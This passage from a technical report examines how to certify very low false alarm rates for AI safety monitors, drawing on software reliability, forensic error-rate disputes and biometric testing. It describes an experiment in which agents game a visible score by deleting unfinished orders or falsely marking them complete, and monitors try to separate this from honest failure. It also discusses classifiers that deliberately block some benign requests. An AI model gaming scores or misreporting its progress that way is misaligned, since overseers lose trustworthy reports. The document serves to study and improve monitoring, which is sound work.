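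The arguments from aviation don't show that testing is impractical for a large AI company that wants to certify a false alarm rate of one in a million, at least per conversation. The aviation target is about 2.8 failures per million billion inputs, which is 360 million times stricter. If a monitor takes one second per conversation, a test of 3 million conversations takes 35 days on one machine and less than an hour on 1,000 machines. Anthropic's search for tests with internet access covered far more than that, at 481 million transcripts. The aviation arguments are still relevant to claims of one in a billion, to rare groups of users, and to small companies with little traffic.

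Computing power has also changed the debate about conventional software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years and found their basic message still valid. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, because they had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can gather. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was right. For a monitor, the oracle is whoever decides that a case was innocent, and at a false alarm rate of one in a million, a few wrong labels can change the result.

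### Combining prior confidence with a clean test

The main reply to this pessimism is that assessors know something before they test, and can use that knowledge without claiming to know more. The idea grew partly out of a dispute about Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software in its primary protection system was supposed to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands, which are occasions when the system has to act. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system, and regulators accepted this less strict requirement. Later testing supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

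Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, noticed that people in that discussion were fairly confident in the strong claim, so they felt safe treating a weaker one as certain. The paper works out when this informal argument is justified, using a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, for instance 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method finds the one that gives the worst answer, so the result holds for all of them.

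Before any test, the worst prior puts 99% probability on a failure probability of exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The probability that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495, about 21 times 0.0005. But a system that always fails can't pass a single test, so after 50 clean demands the worst place for the remaining 1% is a failure probability of about 2%, which is bad but still leaves a reasonable chance of passing all 50. The probability that the next demand fails is now at most 0.000573, close to the assessor's 0.0005.

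The figure never drops below 0.0005, however many clean demands follow, because the worst prior gives no probability to any lower rate. Bishop and colleagues show that it can drop further if the assessor gives some probability to the system being perfect. That may be reasonable for a short program with a formal proof, but it is hard to defend for a monitor that judges conversations, because people disagree about some cases and no monitor can match everybody's labels.

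Salako and Muhammad use a later form of the method that gives a confidence level for the claim. They apply it to all errors of a car's safety monitor, but on innocent cases the only possible error is a false alarm. Let a be the prior confidence that the false alarm rate is at most t, and b the weaker rate that the developer wants to claim. After n clean cases, the confidence in b is at least

a(1 − t)ⁿ / (a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ)

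In the worst case, a good monitor has a false alarm rate of exactly t, and a bad one has a rate just above b. For example, t might be one in 10 million and b one in a million.

| Prior confidence in one in 10 million | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in one in a million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 90% confident that the monitor is good starts with odds of 9 to 1. A good monitor has a 92% chance of getting through 830,000 cases without an alarm, and a bad one has a 44% chance. If there are no alarms, the odds rise to 9 × 0.92 / 0.44, or about 19 to 1, which is a 95% probability that the monitor is good. An assessor who starts at only 50% needs slightly more cases than the 3/n rule requires, so the method reduces testing only for people who are already fairly sure.

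Errors during testing can also be much harder to recover from with this approach than with counting. In the counting approach, one false alarm raises the requirement from 3.0 to 4.7 million cases. In Salako and Muhammad's example, where the assessor separates false alarms from missed detections, a single error of either kind can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it. This happens because the stated belief allows for the possibility that a good monitor never makes that kind of error, in which case one error proves that the monitor isn't good. The assessor can avoid this by arguing that even a good monitor has some minimum rate of each error. With a minimum of one in a million billion, the confidence can be recovered, but after about 900 billion clean classifications and one failure, the car's monitor needs roughly another 10 trillion.

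All these figures assume independent test cases. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### Where the prior confidence would come from

For a neural network, the hard part is justifying the first number. Zhao and colleagues suggest formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that small changes to an input can't change the network's decision. A correct result on a tested input then also holds for a small region around it. If these regions cover all but a share ε of the inputs the network will receive in use, its error rate is at most ε. The assessor still has to allow for doubt, because the verification tool may have bugs and two nearby inputs may need different answers.

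Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line. Conversations are much harder to handle, because changing one word can turn an innocent request into a harmful one, and the regions around a few million known conversations would cover very little of what people might write. Zhao and colleagues call quantifying the confidence an open challenge, and expect assessors to need expert judgment and experience with similar networks.

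Using a company's track record as evidence also takes many test cases. If its last eight monitors all met their target, a uniform prior on the company's success rate gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it too, which would supply the 90% in the table. But checking the table's target of one in 10 million at 95% confidence takes about 30 million clean cases for each of the eight earlier monitors. Littlewood and Strigini add that the 90% estimate is probably optimistic, because it treats every new product as similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. The published record for AI monitors doesn't help much so far. The lowest overall flag rate Anthropic has reported for a deployed version of Constitutional Classifiers is 0.036%, which is 3,600 times the rate that the assessor in the table would need to believe in.

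## What counts as a false alarm

All these counts depend on someone having correctly labelled the test cases as innocent.

### Label errors set a floor

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on a million conversations labelled innocent, but one in 10,000 is actually harmful. A perfect monitor would flag only those 100 conversations. Because they are labelled innocent, they would count as false alarms, giving a measured false alarm rate of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the target and can't be lowered by improving the monitor.

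More generally, write c for the share of supposedly innocent cases that are harmful, d for the monitor's detection rate on them and f for its true false alarm rate. Then

apparent false alarm rate = f × (1 − c) + d × c

When c is one in 10,000 and f is one in a million, a monitor that detects 80% of harm appears to have a false alarm rate of 81 in a million, while one that detects only 20% appears to have a rate of 21 in a million. A developer who chooses the monitor with the lower rate therefore gets the one that misses more harm. Retraining a monitor until those alarms disappear is even worse, because it teaches it to ignore real attacks.

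Unreviewed traffic has this problem even when harm is very rare. On the invented service with 100 harmful conversations among 10 million, a random sample of 3 million contains about 30 harmful ones. A monitor that catches them fails any test that allows no alarms. A perfect monitor would pass that test 95% of the time only if each sampled conversation had less than about a one in 58 million chance of being harmful. Reading all 3 million conversations at a minute each would take one person about 25 working years, and that person would surely make mistakes more often than once in 58 million conversations.

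People need to read carefully only the conversations that raise an alarm. A harmful conversation that raises no alarm stays in the denominator, but 30 of these among 3 million conversations barely change the false alarm rate. The developer can therefore run the monitor first and then have people decide which of the few dozen alarms were false. The result depends on how accurately those people judge.

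Some developers use a stronger model as the judge, as Anthropic did when it measured the detection rate of self-assessment. If the 1% false alarm rate was also measured against that model's flags, any harmful conversation that self-assessment flagged and the stronger model missed counts as a false alarm. Such conversations may exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

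### Reviewers who confirm wrong alarms

Reviewers can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose its actual false alarm rate is 10 in a million, so that a test on 3 million innocent cases produces about 30 false alarms. If reviewers wrongly accept 27 of them as real harm, only three are counted as false alarms. The exact upper bound is then 2.6 in a million, about a quarter of the actual rate. If the reviewers accept all 30, the monitor passes as having a false alarm rate of at most one in a million.

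A fingerprint error shows how several reviewers can make the same mistake. In 2004, an FBI examiner matched a print from the investigation of the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two FBI colleagues checked the match, knowing what the first examiner had concluded, and agreed. A court-appointed expert also agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

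A developer can measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm false alarms by mixing innocent but suspicious-looking cases into the review queue, without telling reviewers which cases the monitor flagged. If reviewers wrongly confirm at most a share R of these cases, the developer can divide its bound on the false alarm rate by 1 − R, so an R of 50% doubles the bound. R is an estimate and needs its own margin of error. Making the planted cases misleading enough is difficult, because real false alarms have already triggered the monitor and are probably harder to judge than anything a tester writes.

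### Why deception is harder to label than forbidden content

For a monitor that looks for chemical weapons instructions, most of the evidence is in the text. Two chemists may disagree about a borderline answer, but they can settle much of the disagreement by rereading it and checking whether the procedure would work.

Deception and sabotage depend on what the model was trying to do. An agent that reports "all tests pass" after running none of them may be lying, or it may have lost track of its own work, and the report reads the same either way. The model's written reasoning can help, but it may leave out what drove the answer, and it doesn't always contain a confession. Researchers who stage the sabotage themselves, as Shenoy and colleagues did for their auditors, know the intent because they supplied it, but nobody knows the intent behind an ordinary agent run.

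This matters most for the false alarm rate because agents very often fail without meaning to, and these failures account for many of the innocent cases that look like misconduct.

### Hacking or just failing

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small test of this problem in November. An agent had to match four customer orders with their delivery records and enter the outcome and the quantity delivered for each. It could see its score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The score had two deliberate loopholes, and exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking. The agent could remove unfinished orders from the list, or mark an order complete without finding its records.

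To label a run, Kezendirane replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and checked whether it had used either loophole. The program then undid the manipulation in the final state and recomputed the score. Three scripted runs with six orders show why this last step is useful:

| What the agent did | Score it saw | Orders truly done | Score after undoing any manipulation |
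|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six, with honest errors in three, and marked all complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Finished three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Finished three and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The three runs look the same if judged only by the gap between score and real progress. According to Kezendirane, SpecBench, a benchmark for coding agents, counts the whole of such a gap as reward hacking, although its developers report that most of it comes from failures that were not deliberate.

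The main experiment used 60 runs by an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Fourteen contained an attempt to use a loophole, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. Kezendirane excluded the other two, which involved only a failed attempt at a different trick. The monitors read the full log of each run and a computed list of the changes at each step. One prompt defined manipulation as exactly two actions, while the other defined it by its effect, as any action that raises the score without real progress.

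| Monitor | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, two-action prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 8B, effect prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two-action prompt | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Fixed check with two rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt reduced one kind of error by the small monitor but increased the other. Gemini, a more capable model, separated cheating from failure better, with an AUROC of 0.80 under the effect prompt, but the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.93. One false alarm in 35 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The fixed check did best, but that is less impressive than it looks because the check searches for the same two actions that define the labels.

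In a second experiment, the 8B monitor with the two-action prompt flagged 48% of a smaller agent's 162 honest failures and 35% of its 113 honest successes. This suggests that monitors don't simply mistake failure for cheating. In nearly all of the failures, the agent had done more than its score showed, so an inflated score can't explain the alarms.

Kezendirane also tested a trick that no prompt named, which was to raise the share of finished orders by adding extra orders to the list and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 25 scripted examples, though most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. Not flagging them was correct under the two-action prompt, under which only those two actions counted, but it was a miss under the effect prompt.

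When the 8B monitor had only the log and the two-action prompt, it flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar honest runs. But all its explanations were wrong, because they described the agent as having removed required orders. A reviewer who checked an explanation against the log might well have recorded a correct alarm as false.

Even these careful labels describe only what the agent did, and Kezendirane says they can't separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. An agent that marks an order complete by mistake counts as attempting to cheat. The labels are therefore not enough to support a claim about how often a monitor wrongly flags a model for deception, though they may be fine for a company that wants to find and fix bad runs.

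### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

The definition of a false alarm can also depend on company policy. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

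Five percent is 50,000 sessions in a million. Not all of them were mistakes, even among the harmless ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that its safety margin around harmful cybersecurity requests deliberately includes some requests it knows are likely benign. With this margin, someone who gets past the classifier with a slightly unusual prompt may reach only harmless material. Anthropic also said in the post that a new classifier, trained after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

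Whether a block inside the margin is a false alarm depends on which of Anthropic's descriptions one uses. Anthropic describes false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked" in its post on the safeguards, and as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" in the system card for Fable 5.1. Under both descriptions, blocking ordinary debugging is a false alarm and blocking ransomware is not, but they differ on many of the requests in between.

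| Blocked request | Benign prompt blocked? | Use the classifier is not meant to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing ransomware | No | No |
| A break-in test that the client has authorised | Yes, if the purpose is what matters | No |
| Testing an encryption protocol for research | Yes | Unclear, since the margin is deliberate |
| Debugging | Yes | Yes |

The second row is there because Anthropic chose to block professional break-in testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to only the people it trusts. The testers' work is legitimate, but Anthropic intended the classifier to block it.

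Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 50,000 sessions consist of 1,000 attacks, 9,000 authorised tests, 25,000 harmless requests in the margin and 15,000 ordinary coding sessions that the classifier misread. If every benign block counts, the false alarm rate is about 4.9%. If only unintended blocks count, it is 1.5%, or 4.0% if the margin counts as unintended. The company could lower the rate of unintended blocks without helping any users, by rewriting its policy to cover more of what the classifier already blocks.

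Policy changes also make improvements hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of such a drop can come from a more accurate classifier. Another part can come from a narrower rule, since Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 restricted. (Anthropic also narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August, though Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says a margin of very likely benign content remains.)

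To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks harmless security work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. This is a reasonable way to show that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer such sessions than Fable 5, because both were judged against the same grader's labels. The method could not support a false alarm rate of one in a million unless the grader's error rate were even lower.

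The choice of definition matters most to people whose work is close to what a monitor is meant to block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers of Fable 5 saw fallback rates that varied widely by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. The testers were not attacking anyone, so their blocked prompts were false alarms under the first definition. Whether they were false alarms under the second depends on what Anthropic meant to block.

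A developer who wants to certify a false alarm rate should publish the labelling rule before the test, with examples of cases near the boundary. For a monitor with a safety margin, separate rates for all harmless requests and for unintended blocks would be more informative than a single rate.

### Fingerprints and the claim of zero error

Forensic examiners argued about the same questions long before AI monitors existed. For much of the twentieth century, fingerprint examiners presented their method as infallible. Some later told American courts that the method had an error rate of zero and that any mistakes were made by the people applying it. That claim cannot be refuted, because every wrong match is blamed on someone's failure to follow the method. A wrong match can put someone in prison whether the method or the examiner is at fault. In 2009, the US National Research Council rejected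 claims of zero error as scientifically implausible.

Ulery and colleagues published the first large test of fingerprint examiners in 2011. Each of the 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had a latent print, the kind of partial mark people leave at a crime scene, and a clean print from a known finger. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. The researchers knew which pairs matched because they knew whose prints they had collected. This was a "black-box" study, meaning that it checked examiners' answers without looking at how they reached them.

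The researchers also tried to make the innocent pairs hard to tell apart. They chose pairs that resembled the near matches found by searching a database of more than 58 million people. Random pairs would have made the examiners appear more accurate and been a poorer test of their work.

Five examiners made six false matches between them, a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Wrongly excluding a true match was much more common. The rate of this error was 7.5%, and 85% of all examiners made it at least once, so the examiners had a strict threshold for declaring a match.

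A second examiner independently examining the same pairs would have caught all six false matches. When examiners later saw four of those pairs again, none of them repeated the error, but they repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions. Independent review therefore looks much better here than it did in the Mayfield case, although six errors are not many to generalise from. Examiners disagreed mostly on borderline pairs, where a small change of judgment changes the answer.

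### Why a presidential council asked for upper bounds

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised the White House, reviewed methods that compare features such as fingerprints, bite marks and marks on bullets. PCAST wanted black-box studies to measure how often examiners err, and it wanted courts to hear both the observed error rate and its upper bound at 95% confidence. It left inconclusive answers out of the denominator, reasoning that the error rate among definite answers is the relevant one because a defendant faces a declared match.

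For fingerprints, PCAST relied on two studies. The second, from the Miami-Dade police, used 109 examiners and 80 latent prints from ten known people.

| Study | False matches | Definite answers on different fingers | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | 6 | 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33%, or 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade | 42 | 995 | 4.2% | 5.4%, or 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade without possible clerical errors | 7 | 960 | 0.7% | 1.4%, or 1 in 73 |

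The last row is included because 35 of the 42 false matches may have been slips in recording the answer. Leaving them out cuts the observed rate almost sixfold. Excluding them makes sense when measuring how well people compare prints, but not when measuring the risk to an innocent person, unless real casework has a check that catches such slips. The same choice arises in DNA laboratories when samples are swapped, and in AI monitoring when a bug attaches an alarm to the wrong account.

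The Miami-Dade researchers found no false matches among answers that a second examiner had verified. But they had only 532 verified decisions, including some on pairs of prints from the same finger. Even if all 532 had concerned prints from different fingers, finding no false matches would only support an upper bound of about 0.56% on the false match rate.

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but warned that its false positive rate was substantial. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, told its members that PCAST wanted judges to exclude bite mark, footwear, hair and firearms comparisons. NAAG also stressed that PCAST's report was not binding on prosecutors or courts.

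The reaction was hostile. The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) reported that the FBI called the report "erroneous" and "overbroad", and that the Justice Department indicated it would ignore the recommendations. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that the report portrayed commonly used methods unfavourably.

The FBI (2016) objected more specifically that PCAST had overlooked published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria. PCAST asked for a list of these studies, and in a January 2017 addendum it reported that the Justice Department had no further studies to offer.

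Evett and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Finding the Way Forward for Forensic Science in the US* (2017). They opposed treating an examination as a yes-or-no match with an error rate attached. In their view, an examiner should report how much more probable the observed features are if the prints share a source than if they don't. This ratio distinguishes a barely acceptable match from an overwhelming one, whereas a threshold gives both the same error rate. Testing whether the reported ratios are accurate still requires cases where the truth is known, and an AI monitor that must either block an answer or let it through still needs a threshold.

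### Is "inconclusive" an error?

A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Firearms examiners compare these marks under a microscope and report that two items came from the same gun, that they came from different guns, or that the comparison is inconclusive. How a study counts inconclusive answers can greatly change the error rate it reports.

The figures come from two large studies with staff of the Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre. In the first, from 2014, 218 examiners compared cartridge cases. In a later one with the FBI, 173 examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The table covers only comparisons of items from different guns, where a declared match is a false alarm.

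| | Cartridge cases, 2014 | Bullets, later study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,178 | 2,842 |
| False matches | 22 | 20 |
| Inconclusive answers | 735 | 1,861 |
| Error rate if inconclusive counts as correct | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Error rate if inconclusive answers are left out | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Error rate if inconclusive counts as an error | 35% | 66% |

Under the first rule, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero. Under the last rule, an examiner who honestly reports that a damaged bullet shows too little would be making an error, and would do better to guess. Leaving out inconclusive answers avoids both results but lets examiners skip the pairs they would have been most likely to get wrong. It can also reverse a comparison between studies, as the bullet study has the lower error rate under the first rule and the higher one under the second.

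*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and VanderPlas, 2020) compares these rules across several studies and notes an asymmetry. In the 2014 study, examiners answered "inconclusive" on 34% of pairs from different guns but only 1% of pairs from the same gun. The answer was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different, although a jury would probably hear it as neutral. One reason for the asymmetry is that some laboratories don't let examiners rule out a gun of the same make and type from fine marks alone. An innocent suspect then gets "inconclusive" where a more even-handed rule would have cleared them.

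Dorfman and Valliant, in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (2022), treat inconclusive answers as potential errors and argue that one can doubt the published error rates without counting every such answer as an error. An examiner who knows they are being tested can answer "inconclusive" to avoid a mistake, but might have declared a match on the same pair in a real case. If even 5% of the 1,861 inconclusive answers on bullets would have been false matches in casework, the error rate would rise from 0.7% to about 4%.

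Cuellar and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Methodological problems in every black-box study of forensic firearm comparisons* (2024). They object to how the studies handled inconclusive and missing answers and how researchers chose the examiners and guns. They conclude that existing studies can't establish the error rate of firearms examination. Dorfman and Valliant's argument seems more useful for designing a test because it points to a remedy, slipping test cases into ordinary work so that examiners treat them like any others.

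The people who review a monitor's alarms will need an "unclear" category as well as "harmful" and "innocent". Suppose a test on 3 million cases raises ten alarms, and reviewers judge three harmful, one innocent and six unclear. If only the innocent case counts as a false alarm, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is 1.6 in a million. If the unclear cases count too, there are seven false alarms and the bound rises to 4.4 in a million. Excluding the unclear cases from the test altogether would barely change the lower bound, because six cases are a tiny fraction of 3 million. A cautious developer would report the higher bound, because reviewers could reduce the lower one by marking innocent cases as unclear.

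Hicklin and colleagues (2025) tested 156 fingerprint examiners on pairs from database searches and found false matches in 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints, close to the 2011 result. The agreement is reassuring about fingerprints, but 0.2% is still about 2,000 times one in a million.

Courts took longer to respond. In a treatise on expert testimony quoted by the blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), Faigman and co-authors wrote that courts had largely ignored the views of nearly all mainstream academic scientists on much forensic evidence. This has begun to change for firearms evidence. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner should not have told a jury without qualification that bullets came from a particular gun, and the treatment of inconclusive answers was part of its reasoning. In *State v. Adams* (2025), the Oregon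 Court of Appeals ruled that prosecutors had not shown that the standard method of comparing marks left by guns was scientifically valid.

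## When test cases are not independent

Even with perfect labels, 3 million test conversations are rarely all independent. People return to the same topics, company software sends thousands of prompts built from one template, and a single agent run can contain hundreds of similar steps. If a monitor passes one of these cases, it will probably pass the similar ones too, so they add little evidence. The zero-error bound of 3/n treats every case as independent, so it comes out too low.

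### The design effect

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on 3 million conversations from 30,000 users, 100 from each. The strength of this evidence depends on r, the correlation between false alarms on conversations from the same user. For rare false alarms, r is roughly the chance that a second conversation from a user triggers a false alarm if a first one did. If r is 0, a false alarm on one conversation does not change the chance of false alarms on the user's other conversations. If r is 1, the monitor flags all of a user's conversations or none.

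Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of a measured rate. For groups of m cases, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The 1 in the design effect is a case's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 cases in its group. The number of cases divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give as much information. With groups of 100 and an invented r of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The effective sample size of the 3 million conversations is then about 275,000, and the zero-error bound rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million.

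More conversations from the same users hardly help:

| Conversations per user | Total from 30,000 users | Effective sample size | Zero-error bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 158,000 | 19 |
| 100 | 3 million | 275,000 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 30 million | 297,000 | 10 |

The effective sample size can never exceed 30,000 / 0.1, or 300,000. The developer would need about 327,000 users with 100 conversations each to get back to one in a million. Steps within an agent run may be even more alike. If the 3 million cases were steps from 10,000 runs and r was 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 20,000 independent steps.

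The formula is an approximation because it assumes groups of equal size with the same correlation throughout, and because it describes the variance of the rate, whereas the zero-error bound depends on the chance of seeing no alarms. Different patterns of error can have the same r and give different bounds. Suppose a few users have a hobby that sets off the monitor in a tenth of their conversations, and nobody else ever sets it off, so that r is 0.1. Such a user would almost certainly trigger an alarm within 100 conversations, so if a test on 30,000 users produces no alarms, at most about one user in 10,000 has a hobby like this, and the false alarm rate is at most 10 in a million. But r is also 0.1 if a tenth of all false alarms fall on users whose every conversation triggers the monitor, and the rest occur at random. The bound is then only about 1.1 in a million. The first pattern gives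 close to the highest bound possible for this r, so the formula is conservative here.

A bigger difficulty is that a developer can't estimate r from a clean test, because it contains no alarms to compare. The developer can lower the threshold until some alarms appear and measure r there, but r may differ at the strict threshold.

### A thousand people and half a million pairs

People who test biometric systems, which recognise faces, fingerprints or irises, have dealt with this problem for decades. To measure false matches, they compare samples from different people. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each person appears in 999 of them. One person whose face resembles many others can therefore produce many false matches.

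ISO/IEC's international testing standard, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), states that n people provide only n/2 independent comparisons of this kind, because each person can appear in only one. If a test on 1,000 people produces no false matches, the upper bound on the false match rate is 6 in a million when testers treat all the pairs as independent, and 0.6% when they count only 500. According to the standard, there is still little merit in discarding the other pairs. They do reduce the uncertainty, though by less than their number suggests.

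The same applies to repeated samples. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, warn that ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one from each of 1,000. They still accept repeated samples, because recruiting people is expensive. In their example, the same effort yields either 1,200 attempts by 200 volunteers or 240 attempts by 240 volunteers. By the design effect formula, the 1,200 attempts provide more information unless r is above 0.8. For an AI company that already has millions of users, sampling new people costs little more than sampling new conversations, so this argument for repeated sampling mostly disappears.

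Mansfield and Wayman also describe a rule of thumb from Doddington, a speech researcher. To be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, a test needs at least 30 errors. A count of x independent errors has a standard deviation of about √x, so the 90% margin for 30 errors is 1.645 × √30, or about 9, which is 30% of 30. Measuring a false alarm rate of one in a million this precisely would take about 30 million independent cases. The zero-error bound requires a tenth as many because it gives only an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it.

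Thirty errors from three people are much weaker evidence than thirty errors from thirty people. Doddington and colleagues found that a few people cause a large share of a recognition system's errors. They called people whom the system often fails to recognise "goats", people whom others easily match "lambs", and people who are good at matching others "wolves". A toxicologist whose ordinary work keeps setting off a chemical weapons monitor has a similar effect on its false alarm count.

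ISO/IEC give a variance formula that accounts for such people. When errors are rare, it leads to a simple estimate of the design effect, which is the sum of the squares of each person's error count, divided by the total number of errors. If 20 false alarms fall on 20 different users, the estimate is 20 / 20 = 1, so grouping makes no difference. If all 20 fall on one user, it is 400 / 20 = 20.

The standard requires testers to recruit as many people as practicable and then collect enough attempts from each to satisfy a rule such as the rule of 30. A test report must give the number of people and the number of attempts each one made per visit. Testers must also estimate the uncertainty of their results, but they don't have to report it.

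Some ways of calculating a confidence interval for dependent test cases work badly at low error rates. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, compared six methods on simulated data and tried the most promising ones on police mugshots. Intervals that treated all pairs as independent were often too narrow. Four of the methods were bootstraps, which resample the test data many times to see how much the error rate varies. Two of these also gave intervals that were too narrow for false matches. The other two did well when errors were common but became unreliable when error rates were close to zero.

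Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which still work when error rates are near zero, with the variance adjusted for dependence. For false matches, their effective sample size is at least half the number of people, which for 1,000 people is again 500. For errors that concern one person at a time, it is at least the number of people. A developer who applied that minimum to the clean test on 30,000 users would get a bound of about 100 in a million, the same as if r were 1.

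In their simulations, the correlation between comparisons that shared a person shrank as errors became rarer. If monitors behave the same way, an r measured at a lower threshold would be too high for a stricter one, which is the safer error. But monitors may behave differently, because the few false alarms left at a strict threshold could all come from one unusual template.

### One in 200 billion irises

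In the biometrics study *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, Daugman (2005) compared 632,500 iris images from a border-crossing programme in the Middle East with one another. The false match rate was less than 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds.

This count is weaker evidence than it seems. Even 200 billion independent comparisons without an error would support a bound on the error rate of only 1 in 67 billion at 95% confidence. At most 316,250 of the pairs can be chosen so that no two share an image, and those alone would support a bound of about 1 in 106,000.

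Daugman's case doesn't rest on counting alone, however. The software turns each iris into a string of bits and measures the share of bits on which two irises disagree. For different eyes this share is close to one half, as if each bit were a coin toss. Bits from the same iris are correlated, so the string contains fewer independent tosses than bits. If p is the average disagreement and σ its standard deviation across pairs, the equivalent number of independent tosses is

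N = p(1 − p) / σ²

This is again an effective sample size, but for the bits within a comparison. *Iris Recognition* (2020) quotes Daugman's figure of 244 for the 200 billion comparisons, and a University of Cambridge page gives 249 for another set. In 249 fair coin tosses, the chance that a third or fewer land heads is about 1 in 13 million, and the chance that 28% or fewer do is about 1 in 1.5 trillion. A slightly stricter threshold therefore makes false matches far rarer. This is the main argument of the University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, which says that even national databases need only minute adjustments to the threshold.

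A good fit in the middle of a distribution doesn't guarantee a good fit in its extreme tail, where a few unusual eyes or bad images could matter. *Searching for Doppelgangers* found that comparisons between different people gave relatively constant distances, which is evidence against iris "wolves". In an interview with Identity Week, Daugman also cited a direct measurement by the US standards institute NIST, which made 1.2 trillion comparisons and found a false match rate of 1 in 40 billion at 28% disagreement. That is almost 40 times the rate from the coin-toss calculation. Some of the gap probably arises because iris software tries several rotations of an image and keeps the best match, so each comparison has several chances to produce a false match.

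Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI monitors score innocent cases, so a developer can't use the iris argument to extrapolate from millions of cases to billions.

### Repeated phrases in watermark detection

Detectors for watermarked text did have such a theory, but it failed at first. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI model adds to its writing so that others can identify the text later. A false alarm here occurs when the detector flags text that has no watermark, such as a student's own essay.

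*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a common watermark design. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens count as "green", and the model picks green ones more often than it otherwise would. The detector uses the key to count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, each token in a human-written text should be green with probability one half. The detector raises an alarm when the count is more than four standard deviations above the average for such text, which for 200 tokens means at least 129 green ones. If the tokens are independent, this should happen in about 3 of every 100,000 human-written texts.

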